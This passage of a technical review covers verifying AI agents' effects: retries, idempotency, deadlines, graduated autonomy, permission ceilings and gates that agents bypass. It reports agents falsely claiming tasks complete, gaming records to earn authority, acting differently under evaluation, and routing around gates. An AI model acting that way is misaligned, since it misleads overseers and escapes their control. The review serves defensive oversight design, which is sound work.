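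Some client software automatically retries failed requests before reporting an error to the model. In Li's experiment, these retries reduced the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. Operators should turn off automatic retries for any action that has no idempotency key.

### Checking before retrying

When a service does not accept keys, the validator can look for the effect before anyone tries again. Mansoor and colleagues tested this in *Verified Tool Calls*, with simulated tools that failed in four ways:

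- The tool carried out the action, or started to, but the reply never arrived.
- The action succeeded, but a read still showed the old state.
- Only part of the action took effect.
- Another program had changed the data since the agent last read it, so the action failed.

An experiment compared an agent that retried after any error with one whose software checked the postcondition before retrying. The second agent's requests also carried idempotency keys. One task was to activate a customer and send one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. There were 300 runs, 25 for each combination of task, fault level and agent.

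At the highest fault level, checking reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% in the customer task and from 76% to 20% in the invoice task. It also raised the success rate in the customer task from 64% to 100%. Mansoor and colleagues call the reduction in duplicates significant in every setting, but two of the six results narrowly miss the usual threshold (p = 0.050 and p = 0.062).

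A separate test on the customer task compared three variants:

| Variant | Task succeeded | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without checking | 58% | 42% |
| Check, but never retry | 80% | 20% |
| Check, then retry if the effect is missing | 72% | 28% |

Most of the benefit came from checking. The test used one model and one fault level, so the small difference between the last two rows may be due to chance. Duplicates occurred even when the software never retried, presumably because the model called the tool again after receiving a failure message. A gate therefore has to block repeated calls by the agent as well as retries by the software.

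Mansoor and colleagues also warn that a validator that checks too early can reject an action that succeeded. Many databases keep several copies that take time to update, so a check made immediately after the action may read an old copy. They infer this from how such databases work and did not measure it separately. In staged authorization, the mistaken rejection causes a false hold on later actions, and retrying the original action then duplicates it.

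Li proves that when a request may still be in progress, an agent that must finish within a time limit cannot rule out duplicate effects by checking alone. Suppose an agent always finishes the task within 10 minutes, even when its first request fails. After a failure, it must resend the request within those 10 minutes. If the first request is merely slow and will take effect after 20 minutes, the agent sees exactly what it would have seen after a failure until then, so it sends the second request and both take effect. The same argument works for any time limit.

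### When only part of an action happened

If the sample deletion stops after 6,000 of its 10,000 records, it has only partly succeeded, so the validator should check each record rather than report a single success or failure. The agent should then delete only the records that remain. Repeating the whole deletion might do no harm, but if a batch of 10,000 emails stopped at the same point, repeating it would send 6,000 people a second copy.

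Keys help if the service can resume an interrupted batch where it stopped. In Li's tests with such a service, duplicates from partial batches fell from 25% to zero. But Sah and colleagues found that a separate key for each call did not recover tasks made up of several changes when a fault interrupted them halfway through. The operator needs to know whether a key covers the whole batch or one request within it.

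### Waiting until a deadline

Waiting works if someone knows how late an effect can arrive. If a request takes effect within *Δ* seconds or not at all, and reads can lag behind by *λ* seconds, the validator can trust a "not found" once *Δ* + *λ* seconds have passed since the request. Li compared several waiting periods with keys:

| Remedy | Correct when the effect was always 90 seconds late | Correct when it was 40 seconds to 2 hours late | Average task time in the second case |
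|---|---|---|---|
| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys available for every action | 91% | 92% | 0.9 minutes |

"Correct" means that everything happened exactly once. Waiting was the best remedy for short, predictable delays but a poor one for long or unpredictable delays. Few services publish a maximum delay.

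Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, use a deadline to decide whether a task is complete. An operator sets the deadline and the required state before the agent starts. A read-only program outside the agent's session then checks the state every three seconds, and the task counts as complete only if the program detects the required state by the deadline. The verdict is "violated" if the results were readable but did not show the required state in time, and "not determined" if the program could not read enough to decide. If the required state appears after the deadline, the verdict on the original attempt does not change.

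They tested the rule on a live data service spread over several storage sites, with seven models. In one task, the agent had to copy a file to a named site within 30 seconds. Without a gate or any deliberate fault, 23 of 56 attempts missed the deadline, and the agents reported 21 of those 23 as complete. In 20 of the 21, the agent had looked at something before reporting:

| What the agent had looked at | False reports |
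|---|---|
| The target site, which held nothing | 6 |
| The transfer job's status, which showed only that the service had accepted the job | 5 |
| The file itself, which had arrived after the deadline | 5 |
| The total size of a folder, which the agent mistook for the file | 4 |
| Nothing | 1 |

Elsewhere the paper counts four late arrivals rather than five. Asking agents to check their work would not have prevented most of these reports, because the agents ignored or misread what they found. Telling them the exact target and deadline reduced missed deadlines from 23 to 8 of 56, but they still reported 6 of the 8 as complete.

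A final check made too early can reject attempts whose file arrives later. The file eventually arrived in 37 of the same 56 attempts. A validator that made its final decision after 10 seconds would have rejected all 37. Waiting 20 seconds would have reduced that number to 22, and waiting 30 seconds would have reduced it to four.

When Orzechowski and colleagues enforced the rule as a gate, the gate accepted 109 of 112 copying tasks, and no later reading contradicted any of them. The other three remained unverified. Half of the tasks had a deliberate 35-second delay, so their first attempts could not meet the deadline, but 53 of those 56 recovered later. The check compared only file size, so it would have accepted a damaged file of the right size.

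The system's response to a missed deadline depended on the cause. If the agent had never sent a valid request, the system sent the agent back with the correct target. If the request was valid but the service was slow, the system waited. Of the 56 tasks without the delay, this approach completed all 56, whereas always waiting would have completed at most 40. Sending the agent back was fairly safe here because copying a file to the same place twice should leave one file. After a payment, the end of the waiting period would not by itself justify a second attempt.

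### Undoing an effect

Rollback restores the earlier state, for example by cancelling a database transaction before it becomes permanent. Compensation is a new action, such as a refund, that makes up for an earlier one. Refunding a duplicate payment does not erase it, and the supplier or customer may have acted on the payment before the refund. For this reason, Li still counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate.

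Many effects cannot truly be undone. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) makes this point about payments and messages, which leave the systems the agent controls. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers describe any rollback mechanism. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes sorting actions in advance into those that the system can compensate for fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit authorization for the last group. It also warns that compensation is harder when several agents work at once. For example, deleting a record may break the work of another agent that has already used it.

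Compensating for an action whose outcome is unknown is especially risky. If the agent cancels a payment that is still in progress, the service may find nothing to cancel, and the payment may then go through. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies the same safety check to compensation as to any other action, and allows it only if the original effect is reversible and no dependent effects exist or may still arrive. The compensation can also time out, which leaves two unknown outcomes to resolve.

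The operator should also choose the compensating action in advance. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticizes an earlier system, SagaLLM, for relying on a language model to pick the action and its inputs, because the model may invent either one.

### Handing over to a person

When software can't establish the outcome, a person may be able to do so by calling the bank or inspecting the service's internal records. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* allows customers to retry with the same key for 24 hours. If they still have no result, they should stop retrying and reconcile the payment, which means finding out what happened to it.

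Li's results suggest that a poor check can be worse than none, because it discourages agents from asking for help. When an action offered no way to check, frontier models asked the simulated operator for help in 87% of the runs with faults, and only 13% of runs ended in a duplicate. When a check was available, they relied on it, and duplicates rose to about 30%. In another test, when safety software told GPT-6 Sol that it would check before any retry, the model asked for help in 3% of runs with late requests, down from 12%, and duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. The simulated operator normally answered truthfully within 15 minutes, which real staff may not manage.

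Zhu and colleagues say a handover should contain the exact requests and their identifiers, the effects known to have occurred, the possibilities still open, the work that remains, the actions still allowed and the resources already used. A handover does not complete the task, so the gate has to stay shut. Meanwhile, the agent can continue with work that does not depend on the missing answer.

For actions that nobody can undo, the remedies differ sharply:

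| Remedy | Does it work for an action that nobody can undo? |
|---|---|
| Idempotency key | Yes, while the service enforces the key |
| Checking before retrying | Only if the check can rule out a request still in progress |
| Waiting, then checking | Yes, if the maximum delay is reliable |
| Compensation or rollback | No |
| Handing over to a person | Yes, if the person can find out what happened |

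Agents may not be more careful with irreversible actions than with reversible ones. After an unclear result, the agents Li tested repeated irreversible actions without checking in 9.6% of runs and reversible ones in 6.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Combining the remedies

Zhu and colleagues compared five policies for choosing among these remedies in 37 synthetic cases:

- Stop at once.
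- Check and wait before continuing.
- Follow fixed rules based on what each service supports.
- Pick the action that looks best one step ahead.
- Plan up to six steps ahead.

Before the last four policies could act, a shared check rejected any action that might cause new harm in even one situation consistent with the evidence, however unlikely. A separately written Python program then replayed every run and calculated the real effects. It shared no code with the policies, but both followed the same written specification, so a mistake in the specification could affect both.

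The four active policies each completed 28 cases safely, handed over six and left three otherwise unresolved. Stopping immediately completed only the two cases that needed no further action and left 35 unresolved. None of the policies caused new harm or produced a false report of completion. The planner's simulated fees were about 2% lower than those of the fixed rules, but it took 9.5 seconds in total to choose its actions, compared with 0.14 seconds for the rules, so an operator could reasonably use the fixed rules.

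All four received a list that a real operator would not have, covering every way each service might behave, including possible delays and the results of future attempts. In two cases, the intended effect had occurred by the deadline but did not count as a safe completion, because in one the available evidence could not confirm it and in the other it had occurred after the permission expired.

In a second experiment, two small language models each chose the actions in 29 of the cases, for a total of 58 runs per condition. They completed nine runs safely when they saw only the evidence. When they also saw the planner's recommendation, they completed 30 and handed over four. The shared check blocked 317 unsafe proposals in the first condition and 123 in the second. The fixed rules had matched the planner in the first experiment, so recommendations from the rules might have helped as much, but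 Zhu and colleagues did not test this.

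## Widening an agent's authority on a record of verified effects

A company whose agent has completed dozens of database migrations without losing data will probably want to supervise the next one less closely. It might drop the sample deletion, or let the agent start before anyone has approved the plan. This is the slower kind of graduated autonomy, in which authority depends on the agent's record over many tasks.

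### Promotion one skill at a time

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, describe a system in which an agent earns autonomy separately for each skill. For example, it might answer routine questions by itself while a person still approves every refund. Each skill is in one of four states:

| State | What the agent may do | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Observe-only | Study how people work, without producing anything | Guides what the agent infers |
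| Sandbox | Write isolated drafts | Reviews every draft |
| Draft | Prepare work for use | Approves the work before it has any outside effect |
| Autonomous | Act without prior approval | Steps in when exceptions arise |

To move a skill from observation to the sandbox, a person only has to authorize it after a set number of sessions. Later promotions also depend on the correction rate, which is the share of a batch of outputs that a person had to correct. If *ρ*(*t*) is the rate in the latest batch, the rule is:

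```
promote if  ρ(t) < ρ(t − 3)
       and  ρ(t) ≤ the maximum allowed rate
       and  enough outputs pass the quality scorer, if there is one
       and  a person has recorded an authorization
```

The agent cannot promote its own skills, and a person can promote them only with the required evidence. The system demotes a skill automatically when the correction rate exceeds a limit or when new requests differ too much from familiar ones. To regain the lost state, the agent must meet the whole promotion rule again and receive a new authorization.

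Taken literally, the first condition would block an agent that never needed correction, because a rate of zero cannot fall. An operator could easily add an exception for this. A harder problem is that a low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. Weber and Taneja recommend planting occasional errors to test for this. The problem is worst in the autonomous state, where people see few outputs and so correct few, however bad the work is. A validator that checks the effect of every action would still detect the failures.

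In Weber and Taneja's pilot, a language model scored the quality of text written for 40 to 60 prompts per condition. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 once the system had organized an expert's material into guidance. This is some evidence about the quality of the drafts, but the pilot did not test promotion or demotion, so it does not show when an agent should get more authority.

*Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, describes a scheme in which an agent loses autonomy faster than it gains it. One failed check immediately raises the required oversight by one level. Oversight falls again only after the pass rate has stayed above a threshold for several rounds of evaluation, and no person has to approve the change. Zagarella's reason is that missing a dangerous failure is much worse than a period of extra supervision.

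Demoting an agent after one failure would disrupt routine work, because validators make mistakes too. If a validator wrongly rejects 5% of successful effects, this rule will demote a faultless agent about once every 20 actions. Weber and Taneja use a rate to avoid such repeated demotion and promotion. An operator could combine the two approaches by demoting the agent at once after a serious failure and using a rate for minor ones.

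### Five levels for coding agents

Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, a preprint from two Intel employees, propose five levels of autonomy for coding agents. Each level requires certain evidence:

| Level | What the agent may do | What the person does | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Suggest code | Applies every change | None |
| L1 | Edit files | Approves steps | A record of which edits succeeded, and a report of how much work nobody verified |
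| L2 | Edit and hand back work without approval of each step | Reviews unverified or disputed work | Every claim verified or flagged, unverified work below a target, and no leaked credentials |
| L3 | Run several sessions and sub-agents that build on each other's work | Audits samples | The exact file versions passed between sessions, and at least 95% of completion claims verified |
| L4 | Merge and deploy code within a policy | Sets the policy and reviews audits | Signed records of origin, results checked against known answers, a log that others can replay, and automatic revocation |

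An agent earns a level of autonomy for one class of task and loses it if its results get worse, for example after a model upgrade. Many of the requirements concern the company's records rather than the agent's performance. For example, at L3 a fault in one session's work can spread to the next, so the company needs to know which sessions used which files. In Khan and K S's data, a rule that linked sessions less than ten minutes apart found only 6 of the 24 pairs of sessions linked by file records.

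Their data also show how far ordinary practice is from L3. They studied 45 real sessions, all from one developer using one product. Agents marked 322 to-do items complete after editing code, and for 186 of them (57.8%) no check ran between the edit and the claim. The other 42.2% counted as verified, but L3 would require 95%. The developer may have tested some of this work by hand, which the logs would not show. But the prototype detects only that a check ran, so it counts a failed test as verification.

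The levels are a proposal. Khan and K S have not tested whether agents that meet a level's requirements are safe at that level, and they have not built the component that would enforce the levels.

### How much a clean record shows

Suppose an agent has completed *n* independent tasks without a failure, and let *p* be its true failure rate. The chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

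(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean tasks, the bound is about 1%. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure, so the record supports a failure rate below 1%, but not one much lower than that. An agent with a failure rate just under the bound would fail nearly 100 times in the next 10,000 tasks.

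The number of tasks needed grows quickly as the tolerated failure rate falls. A bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 tasks without a failure. A single failure raises the number needed for a 1% bound from 299 to 473. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) makes it a design requirement that agents at higher levels of autonomy face more test scenarios and a higher pass mark. An operator can use the 3/*n* rule to choose the number of scenarios.

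The rule assumes that the validator detects every failure. If it wrongly passes a share *b* of failures, the bound becomes about 3/(*n*(1 − *b*)). After 300 apparent successes, the bound is 1.1% if *b* is 10%, but 20% if *b* is 95%, as in the earlier illustration of a validator that relies on the same faulty evidence as the agent.

The tasks also have to be independent. If an agent copies 300 tables in one night with the same script, one fault in the script could affect them all, so the night's work is closer to one trial than to 300.

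Choosing the best part of a record makes the record look stronger than it is. If a company tries 20 agents that each fail 1% of the time, it can expect about one of them to complete 300 tasks without a failure by luck. If the count restarts after each failure, even a single agent with a 1% failure rate will eventually complete 300 tasks in a row, after about 1,900 tasks on average. Almost any agent will therefore eventually pass a rule that requires only a long enough run of successes, so the operator should count the whole record.

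Even a complete record applies only to similar tasks. Three hundred correct payments of $50 are weak evidence about a payment of $50,000 in another currency. Longer tasks are also more likely to fail. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds at 95% of individual steps and so would complete a task of 20 independent steps only about 36% of the time. By the same arithmetic, a record that supports a failure rate below 1% per step supports only a rate below about 18% for a 20-step task.

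Success in tests may not carry over to real work. As *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* points out, an agent that can tell an evaluation from normal operation may behave differently in each.

### A ceiling that no record can raise

These statistics treat failures as accidents, so they don't protect against an attacker who lets an agent build up a good record and then misuses the authority it has earned. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) therefore proposes a limit on the agent's authority that the user sets at the start and that no record can raise. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

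Let *B* be the ceiling, the full set of effects that the user is willing to permit. As work goes on, the software running the agent proposes a set of permissions, *P*prop. The permissions actually in force are those that appear in both sets:

*P* = *P*prop ∩ *B*

Suppose the ceiling *B* for the migration agent covers reading both databases, writing to the new one and deleting from the old customer table. After 50 clean migrations, the software proposes letting the agent delete from that table and remove old backups. The first permission can take effect because it is in *B*, but the second can't, however good the record is. The system can always reduce the agent's permissions, but it needs evidence to add any, and only a new grant from the user can replace *B*.

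Zhang and Zhang's non-amplification theorem states that changes to an agent cannot extend its protected effects beyond the ceilings that users have set. It has four conditions:

- Every protected effect goes through the gate.
- An action's actual effects never go beyond those in the request that the gate checked.
- All authority that the agent uses or passes to another agent stays within a ceiling set by the user.
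- The agent cannot change the gate.

The proof is a chain in which each set lies inside the next:

actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ active permissions ⊆ ceiling

The second condition is the hardest to meet. In one of Zhang and Zhang's examples, an agent is allowed to run tests on its own machine. The agent's software then loads a new network service without notifying the gate, and the test program starts sending its output to it. The gate still receives a request to run local tests and approves it, so data leaves the machine every time the tests run. The database trigger that created an unapproved notification in EffectMatch's main example would also break this condition.

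The theorem applies to each effect separately, so it does not rule out harmful combinations. An agent permitted to read a confidential file and to send email could leak the file by reading it and then emailing it. Zhang and Zhang also have no general method for setting the ceiling low enough to offer protection but high enough to avoid interrupting useful work.

### When good behaviour earns the next stage

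Suppose a company lets an agent delete single records at stage 1, whole tables at stage 2 and whole databases at stage 3, and requires 300 verified successes for each promotion. An attacker who controls the agent's behaviour can have it delete 300 records correctly, then 300 tables, and then the wrong database. Starting the agent at stage 1 therefore doesn't guarantee that the damage will be limited to single records, because the agent can reach stage 3 through its own actions.

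Zhang and Zhang prove in general that if an agent can use its authority at each stage to produce the evidence for the next, the guarantee that holds is the one for the highest stage it can reach, not the one for its current stage.

An independent validator does not change this result. It can prevent the agent from faking successes, but a compromised agent can still achieve real ones. To guarantee that the agent stays at a lower stage until someone else intervenes, the operator has to add a requirement that the agent cannot meet by its own actions, such as an outside audit, a person's signature or a test that the agent cannot run on itself.

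The recorded human authorization in the Digital Apprentice can serve this purpose, as long as the person has grounds for the decision other than the agent's record. If the person signs whenever the record looks good, the agent can get the signature by producing a good record. Under Zagarella's rule, good pass rates alone can relax oversight, so the overall guarantee is only as strong as the one at the least supervised level, unless the operator separately caps the level the agent can reach.

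Below the ceiling, a record still keeps unreliable agents from getting authority they would mishandle. Even fairly weak evidence, such as test pass rates, is acceptable here, because an agent that games it still cannot exceed the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang warn that permissions will tend to rise to the ceiling and stay there, since past successes never disappear from the record. They suggest removing permissions the agent has not used for a while. This reduces the agent's authority at any given time but leaves the guarantee unchanged, because the agent can earn the permissions again.

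### What should cancel earned authority

A record describes the agent, tools and conditions that produced it. If the company replaces the model after 300 successful migrations, those successes belong to a different system. Zhang and Zhang would have each grant list the kinds of change it can survive. Any other change suspends the grant, even if the agent's permissions are still below the ceiling. They identify six kinds, which can overlap:

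| What changes | Example | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| What controls the agent's behaviour | A new model, instruction or stored memory | Assess the agent again, and continue only if the grant allows this kind of change |
| Capabilities | A new tool or credential | Recalculate the permissions |
| Delegation | A new sub-agent | Give it only what its part of the task needs |
| Task or phase | A move from testing code to deploying it | Use permissions specific to the new phase |
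| Sources of influence | The agent stores text from a web page and later acts on it | Track the source, and review before serious actions |
| Enforcement | A change to the sandbox or the validator | Block actions, and require an update from outside the agent's control |

Cancelling an agent's authority after every change would be simpler, but the agent would lose authority even when the change was harmless. Checking only the agent's list of tools would miss a new memory or a move to deployment.

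Evidence can also stop applying when nothing about the agent has changed. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* separates two questions about each piece of evidence, and counts it only if the answer to both is yes:

```
valid(evidence, now)  and  applicable(evidence, current conditions)
```

An expired test report fails the first condition. A recent report of tests in a calm market can meet the first condition but fail the second when prices start to swing.

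The paper tested this with a trading agent and a simulated broker. The user's ceiling was $30,000 per order, and the policy allowed the agent to place live orders of up to $10,000 by itself. The market then switched to conditions that the agent's evaluation had not covered. Although the model, tools and credentials stayed the same and the evidence was still valid, the system cut the limit to $1,000 and let the agent only propose orders, not place live ones. When the market returned to normal, the system restored the earlier authority.

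Other tests also gave the expected results. Replacing the model reduced the agent's authority, while changing a dashboard's colour theme had no effect. The gate rejected an order approved before the agent's authority was reduced, and the order never reached the broker. With the same evidence and market change, a more tolerant policy let live trading continue with a $5,000 limit. Someone therefore still has to decide how much risk to accept, because the evidence alone does not determine how much authority an agent should have.

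The system's developer ran these scripted tests in one field. The tests fed each change directly to the system, so they do not show whether it would detect a real market disruption in time. Until it detects one, the old authority stays in force. The tests covered only the loss and recovery of authority. The paper also proposes gradual promotion, for example from simulated trading to small live orders, but does not test it.

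Automatic recovery is reasonable when the old conditions return, because the old evidence applies again. After a model change, that evidence no longer applies, so it is better to require a new record and a new authorization, as the Digital Apprentice does.

### Whether a record should remove the last human check

People disagree about the last human check partly because they mean different checks. A person can approve each action, approve each increase in the agent's authority, or set the limit on that authority.

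Several proposals eventually stop requiring approval for individual actions. The Digital Apprentice does so in its autonomous state, and a coding agent at Soei's L4 can deploy software without anyone approving the release. The main argument for this is that routine approval may catch very little, since users of coding agents approve almost every prompt. But Khan and K S estimate that 23.4% of code-editing episodes ended without any check after the last edit (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). This is a reason for caution, because a developer was there to catch mistakes in that work and nobody would be at L4.

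Views on promotion are more clearly split. Weber and Taneja always require a person to make the decision, while Zagarella would relax oversight based on pass rates, eventually allowing autonomous execution. Zhang and Zhang's result favours requiring a person's decision, or some other outside condition, wherever the next stage would allow much greater harm.

Zhang and Zhang allow no exceptions to the ceiling. They object to schemes in which good performance eventually removes the last limit, because such schemes guarantee nothing below the final, unsupervised stage. Zhu and Cai (2026) reach a similar position in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on agents. They found weaker evidence that agents recover from errors, or that anyone can verify agents' work, than that agents can act in more ways. They propose, as a rule of thumb rather than an established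 law, widening an agent's scope only where evidence supports several safeguards, including failure detection, safe recovery and human control.

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) treats it as an open question when an agent may act, and argues that each field needs its own limits before deployment. It also accepts that autonomy could grow with positive feedback in some applications.

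The 3/*n* rule suggests that a record could reasonably replace approval of each action when the action is frequent and easy to reverse, because an operator can collect hundreds of results and repair the failures along the way. Neither is possible for a rare action that nobody can undo. A company that deletes one old production database a month would need 25 years to collect 300 results, and it would have replaced the agent's model many times by then.

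## How the gate fails when its evidence is true

The migration can still go wrong even if the validator never makes a mistake and its evidence is always current and about the right records. The gate enforces only the requirements someone wrote, and only on the routes someone connected to it.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Perhaps only the billing team could see customers' bank details in the old database, and the copying script did not carry over that restriction. Every record reaches the new database intact, the backup works and the number of invoices stays the same, so the postcondition is true. But every employee can now read the bank details.

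Comparing the whole outcome with an approved one, as EffectMatch does, would catch this only if the approved outcome covered access rights. Another option is to list everything that changed and let someone judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes YoloFS, a file system that lists the files created, changed or deleted after each command and lets the agent undo the changes.

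Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task. YoloFS still held them for the user to review, but a user could make the same mistake, because even with a complete list of changes, someone has to recognize which ones are wrong.

An agent can also drop a requirement during the task. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026, preprint) describes an agent that revises its plan while deploying software. The new plan omits a required review and counts the task as finished once the live service responds. The paper's system compares each new goal with the one it replaces and rejects this one as weaker. However, this comparison cannot add a requirement that was missing from the original task.

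### Harm in the first phase

Harm can also begin before the first check, as with the exposed bank details. If the validator does check access rights after the copying phase, the gate will block the deletion, but employees may already have seen the details.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Among the cases where they could tell whether recovery was possible, 40% involved a permanent loss or leak, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to repair. People are more likely to report serious losses, so the true share of permanent damage is probably lower.

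A small first phase limits only some kinds of harm. Deleting 1% of the records puts 1% of them at risk, but leaking a single password can expose the whole system.

The remedy is to hold the effect back until someone has checked it. YoloFS writes an agent's changes to a separate area. The agent sees the changed files, but the real files stay the same until the user accepts the changes, and the agent cannot accept them itself. Reading a secret cannot be undone, so YoloFS can ask the user before the agent opens a file. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it (99%), and users answered fewer requests.

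This works for files but not for emails or payments, which have no effect until they leave the system. Someone has to judge the first such action before it happens. The operator should also choose a first phase whose worst outcome the company could accept.

### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026, preprint) describes an example in which every step looks reasonable. An agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain an API key, a secret code that gives access to a service. It summarizes the failures, writes a note on how to fix them and prepares a message for the team on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent is allowed to read logs, write summaries and notify the team. A validator could confirm that it did each of these correctly, but the message would still leak the key if the summary revealed it.

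Chen and colleagues define this kind of effect as one whose approval depends on evidence spread over several earlier steps. A filter that searches the message for the exact key may miss the leak if the agent has encoded or rephrased the secret.

Cordon, their system, therefore treats the whole task as one transaction. It records which results came from which earlier ones:

```
log containing the key → summary → Slack message
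```

It makes local changes in a temporary copy and holds outgoing messages in an outbox. Before releasing anything, it checks the complete path against its rules, one of which forbids sending unauthorized recipients anything derived from a secret.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led to a harmful effect when run without protection. Cordon prevented all 45 effects, while the researchers' own versions of existing defences prevented 14, detected five afterwards and missed 26. The workflows covered five kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address, so the result shows that the rules work but doesn't measure how many harmful combinations they would miss in ordinary use.

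With Cordon, success rates did not fall on samples of two standard benchmarks, but the average task time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when a person approved every risky transaction. Cordon's protection covers only tools whose effects it can observe, and it cannot recall a message after releasing it.

The order of steps can also matter. In Zhu and Wang's main example, an agent may select an unreviewed version of a program, and it may direct customers to whichever version is selected. Doing both without a review in between gives customers unreviewed code:

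```
allowed:    select unreviewed version → record review → direct customers to it
forbidden:  select unreviewed version → direct customers to it
```

The last action is identical in both sequences, so a check that considers only that action returns the same result for both. A staged gate can fail in the same way if it checks only the latest effect. The gate for directing customers to the new version should require a verified review as well as a verified selection.

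Zhu and Wang built 48 cases in which the agent's plan departed from the approved task. A fixed list of permitted actions let 33 of them reach a forbidden state. A check of the final state detected the same 33, but only after the effects had occurred. The full system stopped all 48 and completed 48 matching legitimate tasks. Someone must describe every relevant state and effect in advance, and the system's guarantee covers only what that description includes.

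### Routes the gate does not cover

The broker in the migration holds the database password, but the company's customer-support software might also be able to delete customer records. If the agent can use that software, it can delete records while the gate is shut.

This is a common problem with coding agents. In 77 of Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports, a restriction on one tool did not apply to another tool that could reach the same files. In 52, a filter that checked a command's wording missed its effect. One report can count towards both totals. The agent does not have to be malicious to find another route. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that agents are designed to look for alternatives after a refusal. This is useful when a file is missing but harmful when the user objects to the action itself.

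The remedy is to put the gate as close as possible to what it protects. YoloFS applies its rules inside the file system, so a rule about a file holds whichever program opens it. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026), a paper by the founders of a security company, extends this idea to other effects. It treats actions with the same effect as equivalent and requires the gate to cover all of them. For example, an email, a web request and a message to another agent can all carry the same data out of a company.

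The difficulty is finding every route. Zheng and Yang assume that the gate covers them all, and most proofs about gates rest on the same assumption. An operator therefore has to establish separately that the gate covers every route, and check again whenever the agent gets a new tool.

Software between the gate and the effect can also change an approved action. In one of Zheng and Yang's examples, the gate approves a payment to a merchant identified by a short name, and another program replaces that name with a bank account number. If the program supplies the wrong number, the payment goes to the wrong account even though every signature is valid. Their system requires a signed directory entry that links the name to the account.

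Zheng and Yang's system blocked all 2,560 simulated attacks, which covered 32 kinds of fault, and completed all 700 harmless tasks. They designed both the system and the attacks, so these results mainly confirm that the system follows its rules. It would still accept a wrong account number if the directory contained the error.

### Permissions that outlast their phase

During the copying phase, the migration agent must read complete customer records. It needs only the record numbers to delete the originals. If it keeps the wider access, a misleading instruction in a later phase could lead it to use that access for something else, even though every gate opened correctly.

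The single-author preprint *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tests PORTICO, a remedy designed for coding agents. In the main example, an agent changes a setting in one file and needs temporary access to a second. PORTICO grants access to the second file and revokes it once the tests pass. PORTICO runs the tests itself, and the agent cannot end or extend its access by claiming to have finished.

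Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never cancelled them:

| | PORTICO | Permissions never cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Agent could reread a file after the phase closed | 0 of 10 runs | 10 of 10 runs |
| Forbidden write after closing, scripted test | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Forbidden action after closing, test with a live model | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
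| Tasks completed in a supplementary test on real projects | 31 of 42 | 42 of 42 |

The first three rows follow almost directly from the design, since a permission that nobody cancels keeps working. The last row is more informative because it shows that cancellation can make tasks fail. Tasks failed when a permission closed too early, when the rules provided no way to renew it, or when the agent did not ask for it again. In a separate run of 14 tasks on real projects, both versions completed every task, so how often cancellation causes failures depends heavily on the rules and the agent. An operator who cancels permissions promptly should also provide a quick way to restore them on new evidence.

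Cancelling access does not erase what the agent has already read. A customer's bank details may remain in the agent's conversation after the agent can no longer open the record. PORTICO also controls only the tools connected to it, so the agent can keep a permission that it holds through any other route.

### Decisions that the software loses or ignores

A gate's decision has no effect unless other software carries it out. The preprint *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with human approvals. It required that a rejected action not happen and that an approved action, if still possible, be completed within a fixed number of turns.

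Three models each worked on 100 simulated retail tasks, once with the action approved and once with it rejected. None of the 300 rejected actions happened, but seven of the 300 approved actions were still unfinished at the end. In one case, a model cancelled one item and then asked again about a second that the user had already approved. In another, a model confused the address on a customer's profile with the address on an order. In a third, a model asked for confirmation after finding a price difference, which may have been correct.

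The software that ran the agents lost more approvals than the models did. CrewAI, a toolkit for building agents, left 336 of 672 approved actions undone after a pause because it saved the approvals but did not put the approved steps back in its queue. After the researchers fixed this, all 672 actions went ahead. The tests repeated the same few situations many times, so many of the 336 failures are repeats of the same problem. Google's Agent Development Kit carried out only one of two cancellations when both were approved in one reply, in all three tasks and with all three models. Sending the approvals separately worked every time.

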